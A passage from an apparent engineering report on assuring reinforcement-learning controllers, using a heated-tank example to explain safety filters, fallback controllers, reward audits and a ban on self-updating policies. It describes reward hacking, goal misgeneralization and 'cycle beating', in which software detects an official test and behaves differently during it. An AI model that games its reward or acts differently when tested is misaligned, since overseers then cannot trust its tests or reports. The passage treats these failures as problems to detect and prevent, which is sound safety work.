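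Eighteen of the repairs took less than 90 seconds, while the first one on the pendulum took more than 15 minutes. The old certificate does not cover the new obstacle, so a real plant would need a fallback controller until the repair is finished. The method assumes that sensors have located the obstacle correctly and that the system's equations are known. In five cases the method had to change the policy, and a company that bans self-updating would require a person to approve that change.

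Lv and colleagues also compared their method with shielding, which checks and corrects actions at run time as a safety filter does. In 200 runs of each configuration, the shield intervened between 241 and 5,789 times and succeeded in 97–100% of runs. The repaired systems succeeded in every run and used less computing time in total. They claim an advantage for repair only where the change is lasting. For an obstacle that soon disappears, such as a parked van, a shield is the better choice.

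### Switching to a fallback controller

Unlike a filter, which corrects individual actions, the Simplex architecture lets the policy act unmodified until the plant gets close to danger, then takes control away from it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed the architecture as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation.

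The fallback has to be a different kind of controller rather than a second copy of the learned policy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults the copies share, and that such faults are common in learned components. For example, two tank policies trained in a simulator that omits the thermometer delay will both overheat the water, while a PID controller tuned on the real tank probably won't.

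The switching rule depends on the plant. Suppose the tank's fallback shuts the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds to close, the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the net inflow can reach 0.10 m³ a minute. The level can rise 5 cm between checks and almost 2 cm more while the valve closes, so the monitor must switch at about 2.93 m or lower. The filter with η at 0.1 starts trimming requests for 0.10 m³ a minute earlier, at 2.5 m.

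Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the policy's freedom is limited by the region from which the fallback is certified to recover. If engineers can prove recovery only from below 2.6 m, the monitor has to switch there, even if the fallback would also recover from 2.9 m. Jäger's team enlarges the region by keeping several fallback controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. On a path-following task for mobile robots, the design stayed safe when the team injected faults. The controller it protected had learned by imitation, not by RL, but the monitor works the same way for either.

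Switching between controllers can create its own hazards. If the tank's fallback hands control back at 2.92 m, the policy may raise the level to 2.93 m again a minute later, and constant opening and shutting will wear out the valve. Alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each is stable on its own. A PID controller that has been idle for a week may also have accumulated such a large error term that it applies full heat when it takes over.

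Control engineers have remedies for all of these. They can set the monitor to return control only below 2.5 m and after a minimum time, and have the idle PID controller keep adjusting its accumulated term to match the heater's actual setting. Lyapunov functions offer a stronger remedy, because switching among controllers in any order is safe if they all lower the same function. Kushwaha and Biron trace this idea in RL to 2002 work by Perkins and Barto, in which the learned part only chose among such controllers. The guarantee covers switches between a fallback and a learned policy only if the policy also lowers the function.

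### Independent shutdown

Filters and fallback controllers usually share a gauge, a computer or a valve with the policy, but an independent shutdown system does not. The tank's relay protects only against overheating. A float switch at 2.9 m, wired directly to a second inlet valve, could protect against overflow. Because the float rises with the water, the second valve would close before the tank overflowed even if the main gauge read 0.3 m low or the first valve had stuck open.

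The float switch can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, and each trip stops production. It should also trip rarely because it can fail. If it fails once in 100 demands, a policy that triggers it every week will flood the floor about every two years. The company should therefore investigate each trip as a failure of the layers above the switch, rather than treat it as evidence that the protection works.

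### Adelard's monitors and the whole-system argument

Adelard combines automatic safeguards into an architecture with three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range the system was built for. If the tank policy was trained with inlet water between 5 and 20 °C, this monitor would react to water at 2 °C. A health monitor looks for signs of problems inside the model, such as a low confidence score. Adelard warns against treating that score as a probability, since it usually comes from the component whose reliability is in doubt. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against limits, as clips and filters do.

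The monitors work with three regions. The safe region comes from the hazard analysis and, for the tank's level, ends at 3 m. The effective region is where tests have shown that the policy works, perhaps from 1.2 to 2.7 m. The operational envelope, where the plant normally runs, should lie inside both, for example from 1.5 to 2.5 m. At 2.6 m the level is outside the envelope but inside the other two regions, so the policy may be allowed to recover by itself. At 1 m the level is still safe, but the monitors should intervene because nobody knows how the policy behaves there. Adelard adds that real effective regions are less neat and may contain isolated points where the model fails.

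Adelard expects most systems to recover by handing over to a person, reasoning that if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the company would have used one. This is less true of control loops, where an old PID controller can often do the job adequately, though not as well. A plant with one doesn't need to depend on an operator having enough time to take over.

Because learned components are so hard to assure, Adelard rests the safety argument mainly on the whole system and wants the hazard analysis to start there before it turns to the AI component. For each hazard, the operator can make one of three claims:

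- The AI's failure does no harm. Water at 58 °C might only slow the next stage.
- Something else prevents the harm, as the filter and the float switch do for overflow.
- The AI removes more risk than it adds, for instance by sparing workers a dangerous task.

By this argument, the company should examine the gauge, the filter and the float switch at least as carefully as the policy, because the second claim depends on them.

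### What limits cost and what they miss

Tight limits can remove the reason for using a learned policy at all. Adelard acknowledges that the more narrowly engineers bound a system, the easier it is to monitor but the less benefit it brings. With the filter, raising the tank level from 2.8 to 2.95 m takes 14 minutes instead of three.

How much this matters depends on where the plant operates. At the tank's normal level of 2 m, the filter permits twice what the policy requests, so the requests go through unchanged. The filter will restrict the policy more in a plant that makes most of its money close to a limit, such as a reactor that runs as hot as its steel allows. Engineers can loosen the filter by raising η, but it then tolerates less error. With η at 0.5, requests for 0.10 go through unchanged up to 2.9 m, but the filter stays safe only if the tank's real cross-section is at least 1 m²,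 compared with 0.2 m² when η is 0.1.

Other hazards are hard to express as limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing run-time checks for vehicles mostly concern collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A car could pass all of these checks and still take a route that leaves it without charge in a tunnel. The framework also checks whether the rest of the journey would still be feasible after a command, including whether the remaining budget is sufficient. Engineers can turn some of these hazards into limits once they have thought of them.

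Hard limits and fallback controllers don't work against a hazard that no sensor measures, such as contaminated water from a supplier. A PID controller would also send the water on to the next stage, so this objection matters mainly where a learned policy would take over decisions that a person makes now.

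## Auditing the reward signal

Filters and fallback controllers stop only the hazards that someone has encoded as limits. The rest of a policy's behaviour comes from its reward. Engineers build a conventional controller to meet a written specification. In RL, the reward takes the specification's place, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the engineers wanted it.

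The heated tank's reward was −(T − 60)² − 100 × (h − 2)². When the level is on target, a minute at 80 °C and a minute at 40 °C both score −400. But water at 40 °C only slows the next stage, while water at 80 °C can scald someone. The formula also has no term for valve wear or for running the heater with the inlet shut. A policy can therefore score very well while breaking a requirement that nobody encoded. Researchers call such a reward misspecified, and they call it "reward hacking" when a policy exploits the flaw to raise its score.

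Adelard asks developers to justify the reward against the requirements. It also notes that developers typically measure an RL system's performance by that same reward, in training and in operation, so a flawed reward can hide its own effects. A learned component won't respond accurately to every input, so it will fail any requirement written in absolutes. An auditor would find it hard to verify "never above 65 °C" for a policy, but could check "above 65 °C for less than a minute a month, with inlet water between 5 and 20 °C".

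### When breaking a limit pays

Suppose the company includes the electricity bill in the tank's reward and sets a working limit of 65 °C. The policy can save 12 units an hour by heating the water early, while power is cheap, but the tank then spends 2 minutes of that hour above the limit. The reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each of those minutes.

| Saving per hour | Penalty per minute | Penalty for 2 minutes | Net gain from breaking the limit |
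|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 10 | +2 |
| 12 | 7 | 14 | −2 |
| 18 | 7 | 14 | +4 |

The break-even penalty per minute is the saving from breaking the limit divided by the minutes spent over it. Here it is 6, so training favours the violation at a penalty of 5 but not at 7, and an auditor might approve a reward that uses 7. If energy prices then rise so that the same violation saves 18 units, the break-even penalty rises to 9 and training favours the violation again.

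New prices don't change the behaviour of a frozen policy that doesn't take the price as an input. But when engineers retrain it with those prices, training favours overheating even though nobody has changed the penalty. The company therefore has to repeat the audit before each retraining, not just when someone edits the formula. Changing the control interval can have the same effect. If the policy starts acting every two minutes instead of every minute and the program still subtracts 7 per step, the penalty per minute of overheating halves.

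The auditor also needs to find the most profitable violation, which may not be the one the engineers had in mind. If the policy could save 8 units by exceeding the limit for one minute, it would gain 1 at a penalty of 7 per minute, even though it would lose 2 on the two-minute violation. The penalty per minute has to exceed the largest saving per minute from any violation.

Setting a very large penalty, such as 1,000, causes other problems. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. Policies trained with an existing method then never touched the button. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) derives bounds for the weights instead of guessing them. Policies trained with a tenth of the recommended penalty were worse at respecting the constraints, and those trained with ten times the recommended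 penalty did worse on their other objectives. A tank policy with a very large penalty might hold the water at 50 °C to avoid any risk of breaking the temperature limit.

Engineers can avoid choosing some of these weights. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) states the requirements as constraints with thresholds, which removes the weight tuning. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the weights but recalculates them during training. When a simulated four-legged robot was trained only for forward speed, it tilted by more than 30° and had an estimated 0.85 probability of violating its limits. With the recalculated weights, violations fell almost to zero, and the final speed was statistically indistinguishable from that of speed-only training. Neither method helps with a requirement missing from the list, so an auditor still has to check the list.

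### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

The best-known review of reward functions, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), examined 19 publications in the field, 10 of them in detail. Several of the researchers worked at Bosch, the car-parts maker. They developed eight checks, most of which an engineer can do without training an agent. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a definite problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

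| Check | Question for the auditor | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers did so, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept for each successful trip? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
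| Loopholes | Does some undesirable behaviour raise the score? | One car hugged the centre of the track because the reward paid for it |
| Missing attributes | Which outcomes have no effect on the score? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Does the score count one outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy looked good? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
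| Incomplete description | Are the reward, discount rate, time step and end of a run all on record? | Only 1 of 10 papers described them thoroughly |

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, so that the policy gets feedback before the end of a long task. For example, a reward for not changing lanes usually encourages steady driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Safe methods of shaping exist, including some that provably leave the best policies unchanged. Eight of the closely examined papers used shaping, and none of them described such a guarantee or separated the shaping rewards from the true reward.

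For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test this way scored the crash higher, because the car had earned points for progress before crashing.

Passing this check is not enough, as an example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows. A successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The order is right. But a policy that crashes on one trip in ten scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is still better than staying parked. To find how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues solve for the success probability p at which driving and parking score the same:

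p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for a crash) = score for staying parked

With these numbers p is 5/6, so the reward favors driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If a full trip is 10 km and a crash happens halfway, the threshold is one crash every 55 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards in the review would have favored driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

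All of those rewards came from research papers, and one was for a racing video game, so the findings don't describe cars on sale. The designers also had a reason for mild penalties. If every early crash is heavily penalized, training can settle on a policy that never moves the car. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the collision penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), driving research still put too little emphasis on reward design.

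### An audit of the tank's reward in six steps

The first step is to trace every requirement to a term in the reward or to a hard constraint outside the policy. For the tank's original formula, the result might look like this:

| Requirement | Where it appears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 60 °C and 2 m | In the two squared errors | Nothing |
| Keep the water below 80 °C | Only in the temperature error, which treats 80 °C like 40 °C | Penalise heat more steeply and enforce the limit outside the policy |
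| Never run the heater with the inlet shut | Nowhere | Add an interlock, because no penalty guarantees "never" |
| Don't wear out the valve | Nowhere | Add a small penalty for each movement |
| Keep the electricity bill down | Nowhere | Add a price term and redo the penalty calculation |

The auditor should also trace each reward term back to a requirement. A term with no matching requirement, such as a bonus for opening the valve when the level is low, is probably shaping. This tracing can be hard for control engineers. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes connecting classic specifications, such as overshoot and settling time, to specific parts of an RL design as particularly challenging. On the tank, "settle within ten minutes" has no term of its own, and whether the controller meets it depends on the squared errors, the discount rate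 and the length of a training run together.

In the second step, the auditor compares the reward's ranking of sample trajectories (records of how the tank behaved over time) with the experts' ranking. In trajectory A, the water spends one minute at 80 °C and is at the target temperature afterwards. In trajectory B, it spends five minutes at 50 °C. Without discounting, A scores −400 and B scores −500, so the formula ranks A first, but a safety engineer would choose B.

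Muslimani and Johnstonbaugh's team turned such comparisons into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the expert does. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement. If the tank's reward agrees with the expert on 17 of 20 pairs and there are no ties, the coefficient is (17 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.7. Unlike some other measures, it doesn't require a "true" reward for comparison, which nobody has for a new plant. But it gives every disagreement the same weight, so it can be high even if the reward misranks a pair in which somebody gets scalded. The auditor should therefore read the disagreements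 as well as the score.

Two small experiments suggest that the coefficient helps. In the first, 11 RL practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for a simple test problem, and they picked one that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had the coefficient. In the second, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights to make a simulated lunar lander touch down on a landing pad. Six of them saw the coefficient after each change and five didn't. Policies trained on rewards from those who saw it reached the pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the others.

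The difference is large but uncertain, because so few people took part (the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points). The practitioners also had to make many adjustments either way, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it. Even with the coefficient, more than a third of the landings missed. Muslimani and Du's team therefore also trained rewards directly from expert comparisons. A company that does this needs a fresh set of comparisons for the audit, because the reward has already been fitted to the first set.

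The third step is to vary the weights and prices and see at what values the favoured behaviour changes. In the overheating example, it changes when the hourly saving reaches 14 units. If electricity prices have been high enough to produce that saving in any month of the past five years, a penalty of 7 leaves too little margin. Some of these checks need only arithmetic on existing trajectories, but others need new training runs because a small change in a weight can lead to behaviour that no existing trajectory contains.

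In the fourth step, the auditor searches for violations that earn a high reward. One way is to train several policies in the simulator without the safety filter, sort their runs by score, and check the highest-scoring runs against the list of requirements. The checking program must not use the reward, or it will repeat any errors in the reward.

Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated this kind of search across 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. At that detection rate, an automated search would miss nearly one case in five, so it can't rule out reward hacking by itself. The share of correct alarms would also fall in a plant where reward hacking is rarer than in the study.

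The fifth step is to check the sensors and data that feed the reward. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, water at 65 °C earns a perfect temperature score. This can't happen in a simulator that calculates the reward from the exact temperature, but it can when engineers retrain on data from the plant. Sensor position also matters. If the thermometer sits beside the cold inlet, a policy could learn to let in water at moments that cool the sensor more than the tank.

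The last step is to record which version of the reward the auditor examined, with which prices and simulator, and who approved it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a format for this. A Reward Report is a "living document" that tracks what a system is optimising and why. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, describe its six parts:

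1. the system and its context
2. the purpose of the optimisation, and why RL suits it
3. the effects on the people and organisations involved
4. the technical implementation
5. the evaluation
6. the plans for maintenance, followed by a log of changes

The change log would be the most useful part for the tank. When prices rise, the engineers can look up which prices the last approval was based on. The purpose section would also require them to write down why they want RL instead of a PID controller.

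*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) recommends making reward reports part of the external oversight of RL in safety-critical domains. Completing a report is not the same as passing an audit, however. The questions are good, but the answers don't have to meet any standard, so a company could honestly document a reward that favours overheating.

### AMLAS-RL

An audit needs a place in the development schedule, and someone other than the reward's designer should check the results. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose a process that provides for both. They adapted AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an existing method for building a safety argument, because it didn't directly fit RL. AMLAS-RL has six stages, and a failure at any of them can send the team back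 to an earlier one:

1. **Safety scoping:** the team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements apply to the RL component.
2. **Safety requirements:** it translates them into terms an RL engineer can use, and notes which ones conflict with the main task.
3. **Data management:** it writes a training plan and an internal test plan, while a separate verification team writes a plan that the developers can't see.
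4. **Model learning:** the developers design the reward, record it in a log, train the policy and run their own tests.
5. **Verification:** the separate team runs its hidden tests.
6. **Deployment:** the team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs the sequences of events that lead to failures.

Imrie and colleagues tried the process on a simulated wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. The vehicle must reach the destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in zones that could damage the goods, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The reward function gives positive reward for getting closer to the destination and is meant to deduct 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

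| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% reach the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| At most 10% hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy appeared ready in the developers' 1,000 tests, in the verification team's 500 random runs, and in the team's calculations on a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. But when the team started 250 runs within 30 cm of the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of its three targets. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should go back to the third stage. Because the test plan was hidden from the developers, they could not have tuned the reward to pass it.

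The tracing step would also have helped in the example. In the published formula, the collision cost is −10 and the reward subtracts it, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. In the formal checks, the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided" are swapped, so the success check passes only if the vehicle collides in at least 60% of missions. Both are probably slips in the write-up, because the trained vehicle usually avoids the obstacle. But such slips are easy to make and overlook, and the first would train a vehicle to crash if it were in working code.

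Correcting a minus sign would not fix some of the mismatches between the reward and the requirements. One requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 timesteps, but the reward subtracts the same 0.1 for the twenty-first timestep as for the first. The tests report only averages, and many missions could exceed 20 timesteps even when the average is 15.9. The reward also has no term for energy. Training runs could last 500 timesteps although the vehicle has energy for only 250, so training could reward an arrival that the first requirement counts as a failure.

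The success rates are also less certain than they look. With 1,000 runs, 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate may be below the target. With 250 runs, the margin is about six points, so the vehicle's 57.6% could be low by chance.

### Correct reward, wrong behaviour

Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the intended task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the reward, but going right had earned the same points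 as going for the coin in every training level, so the reward didn't favor either behavior.

Suppose the tank has one thermometer in the water and another in the outlet pipe. The reward correctly uses the first, but both give the same reading in every training run. Training may then produce a policy that skilfully holds the pipe, rather than the water, at 60 °C. In winter the pipe loses heat, and the policy overheats the tank to compensate.

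Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. For the tank, that would mean including some training runs with a cold pipe. This change is easy to make, but the designer has to think of the cold pipe first.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few such runs may not be enough. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it may stop at any policy that comes close. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, the two thermometers disagree in 1% of training runs, and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. A policy that follows the wrong thermometer loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. Once the plant runs in winter, the thermometers disagree all the time, and the same policy can lose points on every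 run.

Their remedy concentrates training on the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible policy. A cold pipe would then come up more and more often until the policy handled it correctly. In theory this rules out the problem within the range of situations the simulator can produce. In their experiments on simple grid worlds, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary domain randomisation but still failed sometimes. The method also relies on a correct reward in those rare situations, which makes the reward audit more important.

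### Auditing the behaviour instead

If a correct reward can still produce the wrong policy, a company might prefer to skip auditing the reward and examine only what the policy does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models with RL, argues that a score can't reveal that a policy is gaming it, because gaming raises the score. It advises developers to log every run in full, recording each part of the reward separately, and to look for bad behaviour directly. The logs also help developers explain failures and answer new questions about old runs without more training. All of this would work for a tank, where a run is only a table of temperatures, levels and settings.

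The main argument for checking the reward first is that it takes less time and computing. The comparison between a crash and a parked car takes a few minutes with a calculator. To judge a reward by behaviour, engineers have to train a policy, look at the result, change the reward and train again. Muslimani and Johnstonbaugh's team point out that this takes a lot of computing, and that the reward can end up fitted to one training program or one simulator setting.

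Examining behaviour can also miss a flaw in the reward if the policy isn't very good yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. A tank policy may not discover in a day of training that overheating earns more reward, but it may in a week. Calculating the penalty reveals the problem however long the policy has trained. So the company should audit the reward before training and the behaviour before release, and require both to pass.

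Neither check can prove that no violation raises the score. The tank has so few variables that an auditor could search most of the possibilities, but on a larger plant an auditor can truthfully report only that a search of a stated size found no such violation. A company that adopts the third clause should ask for that statement instead of a certificate that the reward is "correct".

An engineer auditing the reward for an industrial controller would have few examples to follow. Knox and colleagues audited rewards from research papers. The published Reward Reports cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing system MuZero, a film recommender and a hypothetical policy for merging traffic. The vehicle in the AMLAS-RL study exists only in simulation. None of these is a completed audit of a reward used in an industrial plant. Companies may have done such audits privately, but an engineer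 writing the first one for a tank will have to decide alone how many trajectories to compare and how much disagreement to accept.

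## Barring a policy from updating itself

Reward audits, simulator results and limited trials each apply to one version of a policy. The fourth clause of the restriction forbids autonomous policy updates, meaning changes to a policy in service that take effect without a person reviewing and releasing them. The clause is mainly aimed at online learning, in which a program keeps training the policy on data from the running plant.

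### How a policy changes while it runs

Suppose the heated tank's policy chooses a heater setting by estimating the return for each one. An online learning program then repeats four steps every minute:

1. The policy reads the state and picks a setting, usually the one with the best estimate and occasionally a random one.
2. The tank responds, and the program records the state, the setting, the reward and the next state.
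3. The program compares its estimate for that setting with what happened.
4. It corrects the estimate, and the policy uses the corrected one from then on.

A common formula for the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next state − old estimate)

where α (alpha), the learning rate, sets how far one result can move the estimate. At 58 °C, say, the estimates are −19.5 for 40% heat and −20 for 50%, so the policy normally chooses 40%. One minute it tries 50% at random. The next reading is 59 °C, which gives a reward of −1, and the best estimate from there is −10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate for 50% heat is −20 + 0.1 × (−1 − 9 + 20) = −19. That is better than −19.5, so from now on the policy chooses 50% whenever the water is at 58 °C.

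One minute of data has changed the controller. In a neural network, the update also changes the estimates for other states, because the same weights produce all of them. Correcting the estimate at 58 °C slightly shifts the estimates at 45 °C and 75 °C, although the tank hasn't been at either temperature.

### What online learning adds to the risk

The policy now takes random actions on real equipment. If 1% of the settings are random, the heater gets about 14 random settings a day. A safety filter can block settings that would break a stated limit, but it can't block one that stays within the limits and spoils a batch. The engineers could turn off the random actions, but the policy would then have little chance of finding better settings.

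The policy's own actions also determine which data it learns from. If very cold water arrives in the one minute when the policy tries 50% heat, the temperature falls, the estimate for 50% drops, and the policy avoids that setting. The program then collects hardly any data that could correct the mistake. Engineers can restart a simulated tank from any condition, but not a tank in production.

Bad data does more lasting damage to a learning policy than to a frozen one. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low for a month, a frozen policy overheats the water until someone replaces the thermometer, then behaves as before. A learning policy has spent the month adjusting its weights to false readings, and the new thermometer doesn't undo that. An attacker who can alter the plant's data could also change the policy without ever touching the controller. When a UN working party discussed CLEPA and OICA's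 *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, called "poisoned data" a major issue. (CLEPA represents European parts suppliers.)

A policy that updates itself can also forget what it learned earlier. Over 90 summer days, the program collects about 130,000 records, none of which cover winter inlet water at 5 °C. Training on these records alters weights that the policy also needs in winter, so it may handle the first cold week worse than it did at release. If old winter records are available, mixing them into the training data helps.

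If every car learns separately, a car in northern Norway and one in southern Spain that left the factory with the same policy will have different policies a year later. A crash investigator would need the exact weights from the moment of the crash, and the manufacturer could no longer name the faulty version in a recall notice. In the discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), CLEPA's expert raised learning by individual vehicles, rather than across the fleet, as an open regulatory issue.

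### Twenty-four hours of evidence

The main argument for the ban is that test evidence applies only to the version tested. Retraining can introduce new errors anywhere in a policy, and Adelard notes that even reordering the training data can significantly change the result.

Suppose the tank's policy updates every night, so each version runs for 24 hours before the next replaces it. If a version runs that long without a dangerous failure, the 3 ÷ n rule gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ 24 = 0.125 per hour, or one failure every eight hours. The limit for SIL 1, the most lenient safety integrity level, is 12,500 times lower.

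| Arrangement | Failure-free hours per version | What they show: failures are rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars that each learn separately every night, driving 8 hours a day | 8 | 1 in 2.7 hours |
| One tank, new version every night | 24 | 1 in 8 hours |
| One tank, new version every quarter | 2,190 | 1 in 730 hours |
| 1,000 cars sharing one version, replaced every night | 8,000 | 1 in 2,667 hours |
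| 1,000 cars sharing one version for a year | 2.92 million | 1 in 973,000 hours |

A fleet operator therefore has much more to lose from online learning than the owner of one tank, who could never collect enough operating hours to prove a low failure rate anyway.

How much software each update changes also matters. Some newer cars use an "end-to-end" system, in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task. The concerns about such systems in a Japanese paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Retraining an end-to-end model can change any part of the driving, whereas a new lane detector in a more conventional car at least leaves the route planner's code unchanged.

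### Does evidence carry over between similar versions?

Treating every version of the policy as entirely new seems too strict. An update may change each weight by a thousandth, and an engineer could reasonably expect the updated policy to behave much like the previous one.

How much carries over depends on how often the two versions act differently. Imagine running both from the same starting point under identical conditions. As long as they choose the same actions, they have the same failures. In any hour, then,

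chance that the new version fails ≤ chance that the old version fails + chance that the two disagree

Suppose engineers have evidence that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 hours. To apply that evidence to an updated policy, they would have to show that its decisions differ from the original's about as rarely. At one decision a minute, that means no more than one different decision in six million, and an update that changes so little is hardly worth making.

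The engineers can do better by showing that the disagreements are harmless. Suppose each percentage point of heater power raises the tank's settling temperature by 1 °C. If two versions never differ by more than two points, and both reduce the heat as the water warms, the tank's settling temperatures under the two versions will be within 2 °C of each other. Engineers could check the two-point limit on a grid of tank states, but for a car that steers by camera, they could check a similar limit on only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

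Small changes also add up. Thirty nightly updates of two points each could move a setting by 60 points. Each new version must therefore be compared with the last fully tested one, not with yesterday's. And a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the actions. In the earlier example, a correction of 1 to a single estimate moved the heater from 40% to 50%.

Tests of the float switch, the safety filter and the gauge remain valid whichever policy is running, as long as their results don't depend on the policy behaving well. Engineers can also compare policies on recorded data to decide where to concentrate new tests. But Adelard thinks any change to the inputs of the training process will probably mean revalidating the trained model completely.

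Adelard recognises that continuous learning is useful, especially where conditions change slowly or operators can give feedback. But it considers assurance probably infeasible in most cases, because the safety argument would have to cover every version of itself that the program might produce.

### Enforcing the ban

Engineers have to build the ban into the system, because a written rule won't stop a training program that has write access to the controller. The controller should hold the code that runs the policy but not the code that trains it, and it should read the policy's weights from memory it can't write to. Retraining still needs plant data, which can travel over a one-way link to a separate training computer, and only a released policy should come back.

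A digital signature protects the released file. Software computes a fingerprint of the file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The person responsible for the release signs the fingerprint with a private key. The controller checks the signature before it loads the policy and refuses any file that fails. The signature shows who released the file, but not that anyone tested it. If a script holds the key and signs whatever each night's training produces, the ban on self-updating has no effect, even though every check passes.

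Before it is signed, a retrained version goes back through the simulator, the reward audit (if prices or the formula have changed), shadow mode and a limited trial. Someone other than the person who trained it should decide whether to release it. The version record should contain everything that could affect the result. Adelard lists the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. For an RL policy, the company should add the reward, the simulator version and the random seeds used for training. The plant's log should also show which version chose each action.

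The company also needs a controller to fall back on. If someone finds a dangerous fault in the policy, retraining could take weeks, but switching to the PID controllers takes minutes. The company could instead return to the previous version of the policy, but that isn't always safe. If the engineers retrained the policy because the tank got a bigger heater, they tested the previous version only with the smaller heater.

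Finally, someone should check that the ban is working. A program can compare the installed file's fingerprint with the register every day. Once a month, engineers can also feed the controller 1,000 recorded sequences of readings and confirm that it returns the same settings as on the day of release. This second check would reveal changes outside the policy file. *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (Krid, 2023) sets out the position of FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs, that it should be possible to test throughout a vehicle's life whether valid AI software is installed. The federation also wants tests that can detect "cycle beating", in which software recognises an official test and behaves differently during it.

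### Borderline cases

A ban on self-updating is easy to apply to a program that rewrites a policy's weights every night, but many controllers change in smaller ways. A sensible test is whether engineers could have examined, before release, every form the controller can take.

Some policies have an internal memory, which lets them infer, for example, from the past hour that a heater is weak. The memory's contents change constantly, but the policy uses them according to fixed rules, so the same history always produces the same action. A PID controller's accumulated error works the same way. The clause should allow this kind of memory, provided the engineers account for how long the policy will run. If every simulated run lasted eight hours and the real policy runs for three months, its memory may reach values that no test covered, so the engineers should either run longer tests or reset the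 memory every eight hours.

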